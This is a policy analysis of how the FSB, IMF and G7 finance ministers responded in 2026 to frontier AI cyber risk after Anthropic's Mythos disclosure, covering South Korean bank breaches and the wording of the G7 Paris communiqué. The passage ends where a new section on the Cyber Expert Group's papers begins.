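In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Andrew Bailey (2026), the FSB's chair, called the potential effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the "most immediate concern" for the financial system. The letter is dated 28 August 2026, and the FSB published it on 31 August, before the ministers and governors' meeting in Asheville, North Carolina.

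When Bailey called cyber risk the "most immediate concern", he probably meant the most urgent of the problems that frontier AI creates. The phrase comes in a passage on frontier AI in the FSB's (2026) press release, after separate warnings about government debt, private credit and borrowing to buy shares. Some coverage, such as *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026), described cyber risk as the most immediate concern facing the global financial system.

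Bailey wrote that frontier AI may change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk", and that this could undermine confidence across the system, especially because so many firms rely on the same few outside service providers (Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). Bailey asked firms to prepare for simultaneous outages at several firms, or an outage in a technology they share, and to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning from empty machines. Bailey also warned that a faster flow of patches can cause operational problems if banks' testing and recovery procedures don't keep up.

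The letter is better evidence of what senior officials feared than of how likely the danger is. It is two pages long, according to *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026), and Bailey wrote only that frontier AI "may" have these effects.

The IMF published the main chapter of its *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026) in Bangkok on 13 October. The report covers three prominent risks: a fall in the price of AI-related assets, a sharp rise in government bond yields, and cyberattacks. According to Xinhua's summary, *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026), none of them necessarily threatens stability by itself, but existing weaknesses in the financial system could amplify them.

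In more than 70% of reported cases so far in 2026, software providers had "almost no time to patch" a vulnerability before attackers exploited it, according to Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, the IMF's own article on the report. They write that this share has more than doubled since 2021, when providers typically had close to 300 days. Colliander (2026), in the Swedish news article *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*, instead reports an increase of 20 percentage points from the year before. The two comparisons are compatible if the share was below about 35% in 2021 and around 50% in 2025, but the IMF article includes only the comparison with 2021.

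The 70% figure concerns the time that software makers had to produce a patch, not the time that banks had to install one. The June note by Adrian and colleagues charts what is probably the same measure, using data from the website Zerodayclock. In that chart, the "zero-day rate" is the percentage of exploited vulnerabilities that attackers first used on or before the day of public disclosure. The calculation excludes most vulnerabilities because nobody is known to have exploited them, so the figure doesn't mean that attackers exploit 70% of all flaws. It also covers software in general, not just attacks on financial firms.

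The figure for 2026 may also fall later. If the data group flaws by year of disclosure, a flaw disclosed in September that attackers first exploit the following spring won't be counted until then. Early figures for any year would therefore overrepresent flaws that attackers exploited quickly.

I would also hesitate to blame the rise on frontier AI, or on Mythos in particular. Much of it came before April 2026, and Adrian and colleagues treat frontier models as part of a broader shift.

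If the figure is roughly right, asking banks to patch faster solves only part of the problem. A bank can't install a patch that doesn't exist yet, so for these flaws it has to rely on noticing the intruder and limiting the damage. It has little time to do so. The security company CrowdStrike, cited by Adrian and colleagues, found that attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they compromised to others on the same network, 65% less than a year earlier.

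### The attacks on South Korean banks

South Korea, one of the four partner countries at the Paris meeting, had a wave of break-ins at financial firms in October 2026. Shinhan Bank reported on 1 October that attackers had exposed the names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers. A day later, KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank reported 89. Regulators held an emergency meeting (Lee (2026), in *Shinhan, Kookmin, Hana data breaches fuel concerns over AI-powered cyberattacks*).

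By 14 October, South Korea's Financial Services Commission had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records, some with resident registration numbers (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The regulator had found no evidence that the attackers had obtained account or card numbers. Two days later, Colliander gave a higher count of at least 140,000 people, citing the newspaper Korea JoongAng Daily.

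The evidence that the attackers used AI is fairly good, but it doesn't show how much the AI did. At first, The Straits Times' *AI tools suspected in South Korea’s Shinhan Bank hack, Yonhap says* (2026) reported only that advanced AI tools "may have been used" against Shinhan, where the attackers got in through a service for loan recruiters. Investigators then found traces of ARTEX, a tool that can automate vulnerability searches and attack planning, according to Lee's *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026). Even so, on 14 October regulators still described the attacks as "suspected" AI-agent attacks and were investigating whether one group was behind them all.

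Traces of a tool show that somebody ran it, but not whether it found the way in by itself or whether a competent hacker with older tools would have succeeded anyway. The state of the firms' defences makes it plausible that such a hacker would have. Regulators inspected 555 financial firms and found deficiencies at 130, including missing patches, poorly supervised systems that manufacturers no longer support, and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. The attacks are therefore weak evidence about what frontier models can do, but better evidence that attackers can reach many poorly maintained firms within a couple of weeks.

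The attacks may also have reduced confidence in the banks. Demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, fell 3% at the five largest banks between 30 September and 11 October, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion, according to *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026). But such deposits also move with pay days and investment opportunities, and the total includes Woori and NH NongHyup, which were not on the regulator's list of affected firms. Figures for each bank would show whether customers were leaving the ones that had lost data.

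ARTEX is a Chinese open-source tool, so Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos would not have kept the attackers from getting ARTEX. Its developer stopped updating it after the attacks, but anyone who already has a copy can keep using it.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages. A software company has its own source code, can test its products openly and can fix a flaw once for all its customers. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, calls frontier models a "game changer" for cyber threats but also describes significant opportunities for defence, including finding vulnerabilities and responding to incidents faster. Woori Bank already uses an AI tool, Xint, to generate attack scenarios and test its own systems, and KB Kookmin is trying out AI defences from several security firms.

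Whether better vulnerability finding helps defenders more than attackers depends mostly on how quickly defenders can repair the flaws they find. They do best with unreleased software, because the developer can remove a flaw before any customer is exposed. They also do well with cloud services, where the provider can often repair a flaw centrally instead of waiting for hundreds of banks to install a patch. Having many banks depend on one provider makes a failure there more dangerous, but it also means that one repair can protect them all.

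Attackers have the advantage where repairs are slow or impossible. They need only one working route into a bank, while the bank has to block them all. Finding a flaw in an unsupported system with a model doesn't provide a patch for it.

Adrian and colleagues doubt that AI defences will fully offset the new risks. These tools need good data, careful integration with a bank's other systems and competent management, which many firms lack. They can also introduce vulnerabilities. The gap between risks and defences is likely to be widest in poorer countries, where banks use much of the same global software but have fewer people to maintain it. These banks also often buy specialised programs from small vendors that are slow to issue patches.

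Defenders could still gain more than attackers in the long run, as developers fix flaws in widely used code and replace the oldest systems. The next few years look worse for defenders, because attackers can adopt a new model within days, while a bank may need years to replace an old payment system. NH NongHyup, for instance, does not plan to introduce its own AI system for testing its defences until the second half of 2027.

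## How did one company's model reach the finance ministers' agenda in six weeks?

Mythos quickly reached the ministers' agenda, largely because the US Treasury was already worried about attacks on banks and ministers from around the world met in Washington a week after Anthropic's disclosure. The G7 also already handled cyber risk, so nobody had to create a new forum. By the time the Paris meeting opened, 41 days after the disclosure, the subject had widened from one model to the strongest models of several companies.

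### The Treasury meeting of 7 April

On the day of the disclosure, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of several large American banks at the Treasury in Washington. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) names five of the chief executives summoned: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase, the only bank among Glasswing's launch partners, could not attend. Anonymous sources gave reporters the names and said the officials had arranged the meeting at short notice. The Fed and the banks declined to comment.

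Two senior officials have confirmed the meeting on the record. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, said on Fox News that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers, who were in town for other meetings. Bessent gave a similar account in a 13 April interview, transcribed in Semafor's *Bessent* (2026), but he complained that the story had become "overdramatized" and denied that the meeting's purpose was to sound the alarm.

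The accounts of how the meeting came about are compatible, since officials can summon people at short notice who are already in town. The officials differed more in tone, with Hassett speaking of "a sense of urgency" and Bessent making the meeting sound routine. But Bessent probably wasn't dismissing the danger, since he said in the same interview that both the probability and the severity of cyber risk had increased.

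Hassett also said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision. The company had been talking to US officials about the model before the launch, so both accounts may be partly true.

The Treasury was interested in the issue before the meeting. A week before the disclosure, Bessent and Vice President JD Vance had questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and two security companies about AI and cyberattacks, according to a CNBC report cited in Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). A few weeks earlier, in Dallas, Bessent had also warned about attacks on financial institutions.

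*Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) traces this interest to banks' warnings that advanced models could leave the Fed's payment systems vulnerable. One of these systems, Fedwire, carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and the private alternatives lack the capacity to replace it. Mueller's sources are also anonymous, but their account would explain why the Treasury took the lead instead of leaving the matter to the government's cybersecurity officials.

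### Should officials warn a few banks in private?

The way Bessent and Powell delivered their warning drew criticism. In the Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, objected that the meeting had produced "no rules, no written record, and no public statement". (An outsider can't know whether the Treasury kept private notes, but neither it nor the Fed released an account of what the bankers heard.)

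Shah worries mainly about the legal consequences if one of these banks later suffers a serious breach. Shareholders could argue that its directors ignored a warning from the country's two most senior financial officials, or that the bank should have told investors about the risk. The Federal Trade Commission could argue that the bank's security was unreasonable given what its chief executive knew. No court has yet decided whether such a warning obliges a board to act. Without an official record, each side would also have to reconstruct what Bessent and Powell said.

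Shah therefore wants the financial regulators and the US cybersecurity agency CISA to issue joint guidance on when such a meeting is justified and which institutions' chief executives must attend. The agencies would write a summary, which could stay confidential, and each firm would pass it to its board's risk committee and document its response.

Bessent and Powell had good reason to act fast. Mythos Preview could turn a published patch into a working exploit in less than a day, and the bankers were already in Washington. Formal procedures can take years to get right. American regulators adopted a common rule for reporting cyber incidents at banks in 2021, after years of informal coordination. The same year, the government issued pipeline security directives after a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, then spent two years revising them. Shah uses both cases to argue for formal procedure,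 but they also show why officials in a hurry might avoid it. Agencies also have a less admirable reason to avoid it, which Shah acknowledges. Litigants can demand written records, and these can limit what the agencies do later.

Most of the proposal would take little time, however. Officials can write a summary a few days after a meeting, and Shah would let them call a meeting even if the listed conditions were not met. The guidance would help smaller banks and foreign ones less, since they would still depend on someone to pass on the warning.

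Canada's finance ministry and central bank met privately with bank executives on 10 April. A ministry spokesperson promptly confirmed the meeting and said that Anthropic's model had come up.

### The spring meetings in Washington

The following week, the spring meetings of the IMF and World Bank brought finance ministers and central bankers to Washington. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, had already warned in an interview that aired on 12 April that the world could not yet protect the international monetary system against "massive cyber risks", and that "time is not our friend on this one" (CBS News' *Full transcript* (2026)). Two days later Tobias Adrian, lead author on the IMF's June note on AI and cybersecurity, urged governments to "stay at the frontier" of the threats (Bloomberg's *IMF Urges Nations to Stay at Frontier of Mounting AI Risks* (2026)).

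Press accounts differ on how much of the week Mythos took up. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026), a Financial Times story, reports that concern over the model dominated the discussions. The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that the war in the Middle East dominated and that Mythos added "a layer of dread". The Star's account fits the official G7 record better, though informal conversations may well have differed from the formal sessions.

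The public remarks that week were alarmed but short on detail:

- Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, joked darkly that after the Gulf crisis one might wake up to find that Anthropic had found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open".
- On 14 April Christine Lagarde of the European Central Bank praised Anthropic as responsible, but said that in the wrong hands the model "could be really bad".
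- On 15 April François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's finance minister, said that Mythos "requires our full attention" and that he wanted to raise it with his counterparts.
- On 16 April John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said that AI's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities had advanced faster than many had expected.

Few knew how large an advance Mythos was. Some European regulators said they had not been kept informed, because most of them had no access to the model.

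They also had no common view of what to do. Lagarde said everybody wanted a framework to work within, but she didn't think one existed. Bailey said that regulating too early could miss the target or distort the technology's development, while waiting too long could let things get out of control. On 14 April, Bessent hailed Mythos as a revolutionary step that would keep America ahead of China (Curtis, *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*). So although he had warned the banks, he also had a reason to resist strict limits on such models.

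The G7 finance ministers and governors held their own meeting on 15 April. The French Finance Ministry's press release the next day (2026) listed three main subjects: the economic consequences of the war, critical minerals and support for Ukraine. It did not mention AI or cyber risk. *G7 finance chiefs say it is urgent to limit Middle East war's cost to the global economy* (Burns and Strupczewski, 2026) reported the same three topics. The ministers adopted no joint statement. Jiji Press' *G-7 Finance Chiefs Seek to De-Escalate Middle East Tensions* (2026), which covers Katayama's press conference after the meeting, does not mention AI.

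The ministers almost certainly discussed Mythos anyway. Two people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the ministers and governors had considered an international framework for governing AI, on the grounds that no country could deal with the Mythos risks alone. One said there was support for exploring the idea, though the way forward was unclear. The Japanese Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), from 24 April, later confirmed on the record that finance ministers had treated the issue as important in both the G7 and the wider G20. Katayama's remarks support the claim that they discussed Mythos, but the evidence for the framework proposal still comes from the anonymous accounts.

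The Financial Stability Board usually coordinates responses to threats to financial stability. But it had mostly played a secondary role on cyber risk, according to The Star, because some members were reluctant to discuss their weaknesses openly in a group that includes China. This left much of the work to smaller groups such as the G7, whose members trust one another more but can't speak for most of the world's financial system.

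### From Washington to Paris

Katayama, who is also Japan's minister for financial services, did much of the public campaigning over the next month. On 22 April she argued that the threat to banks was a matter for finance ministers and said the president of the Eurogroup had expressed "strong concerns" to her in a bilateral meeting (Mondo Visione's *Mythos* (2026)).

Two days later Katayama met the governor of the Bank of Japan and the heads of the country's three largest banks and the Tokyo Stock Exchange. She called AI-related cyberattacks "a threat that is already upon us" and proposed a working group, which she described as a Japanese version of Project Glasswing for finance. She said attacks on manufacturers or logistics firms could be serious but had not caused a loss of confidence in the financial system, whereas an attack on banks might.

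Katayama was less sure about restricting the models themselves. Another finance minister had suggested this to her, but she doubted it was feasible, since future systems might be as openly available as the Linux operating system. She also noted that such models might be useful for defence. She said the working group would look beyond Mythos because other companies would keep advancing too.

By 12 May, when Katayama met Bessent in Tokyo, she was talking about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. She said she had heard that the US Treasury and the companies had made considerable progress on protocols over the previous two weeks, and she thought China could catch up within six months or a year. According to Japan's Financial Services Agency, she believed she and Bessent agreed that Western partners had to keep countries that did not share their views from using such technology as a weapon. Ten days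 after the meeting, she disclosed that Bessent had also told her there about plans to give Japan access to Mythos, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026).

France, meanwhile, had added crisis management and financial stability to the priorities it had announced at the start of its presidency, and frontier AI came under this additional priority. The French finance ministry cited recent events as the reason for the addition in its press kit for the Paris meeting.

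Without naming Mythos, the ministry wrote that recent advances in frontier models suggested there could be "a huge leap in capabilities to exploit cyber vulnerabilities". It also had older concerns, including the financial sector's growing dependence on outside technology providers, a rise in cyberattacks in 2025 and the risk of state-backed attacks on banks. The presidency planned to build on earlier G7 presidencies' work by developing a shared understanding of cyber threats and a framework for responding to incidents together. Frontier AI was thus added to work already under way, which is much easier than starting new work six weeks before a meeting.

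It was still only one of several subjects in a single 90-minute session. As the meeting opened, Jiji Press' *G7 Finance Chiefs Kick Off 2-Day Meeting in Paris* (2026) listed AI-enabled attacks on the agenda after the Middle East and critical minerals.

### What Katayama and Bessent wanted in Paris

According to Japan's Financial Services Agency, Katayama asked on 18 May for prompt patching, access to frontier models for like-minded countries and a united G7 response to any attack, with decisions by the Evian summit. The requests she described did not include limits on what AI companies could develop or release.

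She also told reporters that the American companies could detect vulnerabilities "with a probability exceeding 70 percent". The figure resembles the 73% of expert-level hacking challenges that Mythos Preview completed in AISI's tests, but those tests did not measure the chance of finding a flaw in a bank's systems.

According to Katayama, the United States gave a "very detailed explanation" that day, and no country took a particularly negative view of wider access. Participants mentioned both the G7 and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as possible settings for cooperation. Katayama was arguing for access herself, so her account may overstate the consensus. The rule against attributing remarks makes it hard to check what the other ministers asked for.

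Katayama credited Bessent with consistently trying to get the message across to the other countries. Bessent was having more trouble at home. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported on 22 May that he had privately expressed alarm at the slow pace of AI policy and felt that a top White House cyber official was not moving fast enough. On 21 May, two days after the Paris meeting ended, the White House had again delayed an executive order on the subject.

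## What does the communiqué commit the G7 to?

The communiqué commits the ministers and governors to improving their joint response to cyber incidents and the financial sector's readiness for them, but it doesn't specify any steps or dates. The only task specific to frontier AI is for the G7 Cyber Expert Group to map the risks and opportunities and, "where appropriate", improve information sharing and identify best practices. Katayama and the Japanese press described a firmer commitment to concrete measures by the June summit, but that target comes from her remarks on 18 May and isn't in the communiqué.

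### The cyber paragraph, clause by clause

In the first of the five sentences in the G7 communiqué's cyber paragraph, the ministers and governors say they are themselves "committed to take actions" to strengthen "our shared response capabilities" and to "reinforce the preparedness of the financial sector". Shared response capabilities, such as contact lists, agreed procedures and joint exercises, help authorities in several countries deal with an attack together. Preparedness refers to how ready banks and other firms are before an attack.

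"Committed" is a fairly strong word for a G7 text, but "actions" could mean almost anything. If the seven finance ministries only sent officials to a few expert meetings and held one more exercise over the next year, nobody could show that they had broken the promise. If they had promised that every large bank would install emergency patches within a week, supervisors could count the banks that missed the deadline.

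The paragraph's only example of such action is in its second sentence, where the ministers "note the completion" of a cross-border exercise. The G7 had already held this exercise; the US Treasury (2026) announced that it had concluded on 18 May. "Note" is also more neutral than "welcome", the verb the ministers use for a report on quantum technologies in the next paragraph. The Treasury's announcement includes a long-term strategy for holding such exercises more often, but the communiqué does not.

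The third sentence concerns quantum computers, which could one day break some of the encryption that banks rely on. In the fourth, the G7 instructs the expert group to work on how authorities manage cyber incidents, to assess threats more broadly and to take up "other cyber-related priorities". The last phrase is broad enough to cover almost anything to do with cybersecurity.

Frontier AI comes up only in the last sentence. The group "is undertaking additional efforts" there on three tasks:

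- It is to map the cybersecurity risks and opportunities related to AI. In practice this probably means working out where AI helps attackers, where it helps defenders and which parts of the financial system are most exposed.
- It is to "enhance information sharing". The ministers don't specify what information, or who should share it with whom. A warning about an unpatched flaw in a payment system is far more useful than a summary of published research, and far more sensitive, but either would fit the words.
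- It is to "identify best practices", meaning methods that have worked well somewhere and that others could copy. No bank or supervisor has to adopt them.

The words "where appropriate" come after the first task and before the other two, so the group must do the mapping, but members can decide that particular information is unsuitable for sharing. They may have good reasons to withhold it, since supervisors usually have a legal duty to keep what they learn about individual banks confidential, and an unrepaired flaw becomes more dangerous as more people hear of it. But members don't have to explain why they withhold information, so they could also do it for worse reasons.

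"Is undertaking" describes work in progress, so the ministers are endorsing something the group has already started, without indicating when it should finish.

The University of Toronto's G7 Research Group counts the commitments in G7 texts, and its method offers an outside test of whether these verbs express commitments. *A Good Contribution at Banff amid Global Uncertainty* (Kirton 2025) reported 62 commitments from the finance ministers' meeting in Banff, Canada, in May 2025. The list includes a promise to "continue to take action" on cyber incidents, so the first sentence of the Paris paragraph would almost certainly count. The work on frontier AI probably would too, since the list includes a sentence about ongoing work on money laundering that begins "We are contributing to". But the group also counted the ministers' recognition of a "need to monitor and assess" AI risks, so a text can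 contain several commitments by this test without requiring anyone to do much.

### What the text leaves out

Neither the cyber paragraph nor the separate paragraph on AI mentions Mythos or names Anthropic or any other company. They also set no deadline for the work on frontier AI, require no report or guideline from the expert group, and include no funding, rules for AI developers or promise of access to any model.

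The communiqué's failure to name Mythos is its least important omission, because "frontier AI models" covers Mythos and its rivals. The lack of funding isn't a serious gap either, at least for the tasks in the text. Governments already pay the officials in the expert group, and mapping risks costs little compared with replacing a bank's old software, which the ministers did not ask anyone to do.

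The lack of a date is more striking because the ministers set dates elsewhere in the communiqué. They announced an event on critical minerals for 10 June and a workshop on private credit for the second half of 2026, and they expect an OECD report on digital taxation by the end of the year. They also put the cost of urgent repairs at the Chornobyl nuclear site at €500 million or more, and on financial crime they "commit to strengthen our national" frameworks. The cyber paragraph contains no comparable promise on national rules.

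The communiqué also falls short of Katayama's requests. It omits prompt patching and access to frontier models, and the ministers promised only to strengthen their ability to respond to attacks together, which is weaker than promising a joint response.

The French hosts had also raised the possibility of regulation. In the French version of its press kit, *Réunion des Ministres des Finances et des Gouverneurs des Banques centrales* (2026), the French finance ministry wrote that the spread of AI called for closer international cooperation on "réponses réglementaires adaptées" (suitable regulatory responses). The passage is about AI in general, and the communiqué includes no regulatory response to AI. This may be partly because finance ministries oversee banks and generally have no authority over AI developers. Ten days after the communiqué, the G7 digital ministers' declaration of 29 May 2026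 included commitments on AI safety.

The omission of access is harder to explain, because Katayama said that no country had taken a particularly negative view of it. But a communiqué can omit subjects that ministers discussed, as the Banff one did with US tariffs and a plan to lower the G7's price cap on Russian oil. The oil plan was left out partly because Bessent was not convinced it was needed, a European official told Lawder, Mukherjee and Payne (*G7 glosses over tariffs, pledges to cut global economic imbalances*).

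There is no similar report that anyone in Paris objected to access. A simpler explanation is that the other six governments had no access to offer. Anthropic controlled the model, and Washington had not yet settled its own policy.

### The paragraph on AI in finance

Three paragraphs after the one on cyber risk, the ministers discussed how banks and other businesses use AI. They welcomed discussions among central banks, finance ministries, supervisors and "representatives of global financial institutions" about AI's opportunities and risks in finance. The list omits AI developers, although they know most about what their models can do.

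The rest of the paragraph is mostly about measurement. The ministers appreciate efforts to monitor how AI is spreading among firms and how businesses expect it to affect productivity and employment. They look forward to findings from a working group of G7 central banks that surveys businesses about this. The results "may be incorporated" into the G7 AI dashboard, which is due for an update in November. That is the only future date in the communiqué's part on new technologies, and it applies to a publication about the use of AI rather than about attacks.

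The paragraph probably contains no commitment by the Toronto researchers' standard. Its three main verbs are "welcome", "appreciate" and "look forward to", and the researchers left out sentences with these verbs when they counted commitments in the Banff text. An update to the dashboard would therefore not be evidence that the G7 had kept a promise on cyber risk.

### What was new since Banff

Much of the cyber paragraph had appeared in similar words a year earlier, in the G7 communiqué from Banff.

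| | Banff, May 2025 | Paris, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers' promise | Continue to strengthen shared response capabilities and protocols for a significant incident | Strengthen shared response capabilities and the financial sector's preparedness |
| Expert group's work on AI | Assess AI's risks and opportunities for cybersecurity | Map them and, where appropriate, improve information sharing and identify best practices |
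| Frontier models | Not mentioned | The stated reason for the additional work |
| AI in finance | Monitor and assess risks to financial stability as more firms adopt AI | Expert discussions, business surveys and a dashboard |

The promise on response capabilities is nearly the same as the one made in Banff. The Paris version is vaguer in one respect, because the ministers dropped the word "protocols", which refers to something officials can write down and test. They also added the preparedness of the financial sector, which is a useful extension because the Banff promise covered only what authorities would do after a significant incident.

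Mapping AI's risks and opportunities isn't really new either. The ministers said at Banff that they looked forward to the expert group's assessment of them, and the group issued a statement on AI and cybersecurity dated September 2025. This is almost certainly the assessment they meant, and part of the "past work" mentioned in the Paris text. The group encouraged countries to monitor developments, promote collaboration between government, business and universities, and deal with emerging risks proactively (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2025).

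The communiqué adds information sharing about AI threats, a search for best practices and a reference to frontier models, which together are a small but sensible step. In 2025 the group assessed a problem and gave general advice, and in 2026 it also began comparing what members know and which defences work. The ministers' reasons for acting also broadened. At Banff they associated growing adoption of AI with risks to financial stability. In Paris they were also concerned about what attackers could do with the newest models, even to a bank that uses no AI.

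### Where the June deadline came from

The June target appears in the Financial Services Agency's transcript of Katayama's press conference on the evening of 18 May, a day before the G7 published the communiqué. She mentioned the Evian summit there in two different ways, which are easy to confuse.

She first described her own requests, which she had told the others "should be decided by the time of" the summit. She did not say that anyone had agreed to this.

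A little later she said the G7 had agreed to monitor cyber risks at expert level, promptly share measures among its members and "develop further concrete measures toward the Summit in Evian". This is looser than a commitment for ministers to decide by the summit, because officials working "toward" it can arrive with a draft.

When a reporter asked which specific actions the G7 could take, Katayama named none. She expected the talks to become "considerably more concrete" by the summit, and said the cyber experts and the ministers' deputies would work intensively over the coming month. She also found it "very interesting to see how far we can go" in the leaders' declaration. That sounds like a minister who hoped for a result but did not yet have one. (The leaders did take up frontier AI on 17 June, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026).)

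The participants may well have agreed orally on a month of work that they left out of the text. Katayama was in the room and gave a fairly detailed account the same evening. But she was also the minister pushing hardest for a decision by June, and the communiqué doesn't confirm her version. At most, the evidence supports a working target that one participant made public.

### How "best practices" became "countermeasures"

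On the first day, the Japanese news agency Jiji Press followed Katayama's account closely. Its *G7 Expresses Concern over Rising Interest Rates* (2026) reported that the officials agreed to share information and "draw up concrete measures" against AI cyberattacks. The article attributed the call for a decision by June to Katayama, but it presented the agreement on concrete measures as fact, without noting that she was the source. Nation Thailand ran nearly the same story, with "concrete steps" instead of "concrete measures". That story probably comes from the same briefing, so it doesn't independently confirm her account.

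The communiqué was public by 5 p.m. Paris time the next day, when the regulatory news service MLex published a summary. An hour later Katayama gave another press conference and described the outcome in much more modest terms. According to the Financial Services Agency, she told reporters that the ministers had agreed on closer information exchange between their experts and further work on best practices. Her wording was close to the official text, but she added "such as Mythos" after "frontier AI models" and left out "where appropriate". She did not repeat the June target for cyber measures in the excerpts the agency published, though she may have done so elsewhere in the press conference.

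Jiji Press' second story, which Adnkronos carried, combines the two days. Its quotation from the communiqué starts just after the words "where appropriate", and it gives no source for the "specific countermeasures" in the next sentence, so a reader would naturally take them as the next item in the communiqué.

A best practice might be that well-run banks keep a complete list of their software components so that they can find a faulty one within an hour. The expert group can describe this in a paper, and banks can ignore it. By contrast, a countermeasure against AI attacks suggests something governments will do, such as giving one another's banks access to a model or requiring emergency patches within a few days.

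The Japanese word *taisaku* can mean either "measures" or "countermeasures", so the change from one English word to the other between Monday and Tuesday may not reflect any change in what Katayama said. Translation can't explain the shift from "best practices", though, because the official Japanese version of the communiqué uses the English term, written in Japanese script.

The official translations differ from the English in other small ways. The G7's Japanese text (2026) is a provisional translation, and every page of the G7's French text (2026) has a notice that only the English version is authoritative. The table gives the Japanese and French wording in literal English.

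| English original | Japanese version | French version |
|---|---|---|
| "committed to take actions" | commit to take concrete actions | determined to act |
| "where appropriate" | where appropriate | where possible |
| "best practices" | best practices | good practices |
| survey results "may be incorporated" in the dashboard | are scheduled to be incorporated | could be incorporated |

The Japanese version is firmer than the English original in two places. Its word "concrete" matches the one Katayama had used the evening before, and a Japanese reader could reasonably conclude that the ministers had promised something definite. In the French version, "determined to act" is a little softer than "committed", but "where possible" is arguably stronger than "where appropriate", since a country may be able to share something but think it inappropriate to do so. These differences don't change what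 the G7 agreed, because the English text takes precedence over the French one and the Japanese one is only provisional.

Not all the coverage exaggerated. MLex's *G7 finance chiefs call for resilient supply chains, coordinated financial markets* (2026) summarised the passage as a call for "continued monitoring" of cyber threats. This understates the text, because the expert group is also supposed to exchange information and look for effective defences. But a bank relying on this summary would not have expected new G7 measures within a month.

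### A modest mandate or a weak response?

The ministers had good reasons to keep the text modest. They met six weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, when there had been little independent testing, and all seven countries had to accept every sentence. A detailed plan might have failed because of disagreements over access to American models or rules for American companies. It might also have tied the G7 to Mythos just as other models were catching up. The French presidency had not promised much. Its finance ministry's press release of 18 May described the meeting as a forum for exchange on cybersecurity, and the communiqué goes somewhat further than that. The leaders were due to meet four weeks later, so the ministers could reasonably leave the most political questions to them.

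These commitments can be criticized as too weak for the threat the ministers described. The French hosts had warned of a huge leap in attackers' capabilities, and a mapping exercise with no end date does not protect a bank that needs a month to install patches. The group had already advised countries in 2025 to deal with AI risks proactively, so more best practices might add little unless someone requires banks to use them.

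The communiqué sets no deadline for the expert group to report. That is harder to defend than the ministers' not regulating AI developers or handing out access to Mythos in May, since most of them could do neither. The ministers were due to meet again in the United States at the end of August and in Bangkok in October. They could have asked the group to report at either meeting without spending more money, revealing secrets or settling the dispute over access. Katayama's account suggests that officials did have a timetable for the first month, which may have been enough to keep them working. But because the ministers left it out of the communiqué, banks and parliaments had no agreed date on which to ask what the group had produced.

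## What is the G7 Cyber Expert Group, and what can it deliver?

The G7 Cyber Expert Group is a standing committee of officials from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors. It can publish advice, run joint exercises and pass warnings between authorities, but it has no power over banks, software makers or AI companies. It can most easily respond to frontier AI with another paper of recommendations. Fast warnings about new flaws would help banks more, but secrecy laws hinder them, and private companies hold much of the information.

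### Origin, members and mandate

The G7 founded the group in 2015, during Germany's presidency, according to the Bundesbank's *G7 Cyber Expert Group*. The Bank of England and the US Treasury have co-chaired it since then and provide its secretariat, so its leadership doesn't change each January with the G7 presidency. A country can have several members. Germany's are the Bundesbank (its central bank), the finance ministry and the financial supervisor BaFin. The European Union also has representatives.

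The group reports to the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors. It usually meets five times a year and talks regularly with the financial industry. In November 2021 Janet Yellen, then US Treasury secretary, endorsed a renewal of its mandate, according to the US Treasury's *READOUT* (2021). The mandate has since become permanent. At five meetings a year, the group would meet about three times between the Paris meeting and the end of 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in that same period.

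The group's co-chairs in 2025 were Cory Wilson, the US Treasury's deputy assistant secretary for cybersecurity, and Duncan Mackinnon, the Bank of England's executive director for supervisory risk (the US Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Publishes Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response*). Such officials know the subject well, but they can't commit a government to new laws or spending. When a question becomes political, as access to American models did, they have to leave it to ministers.

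### The "Fundamental Elements" papers

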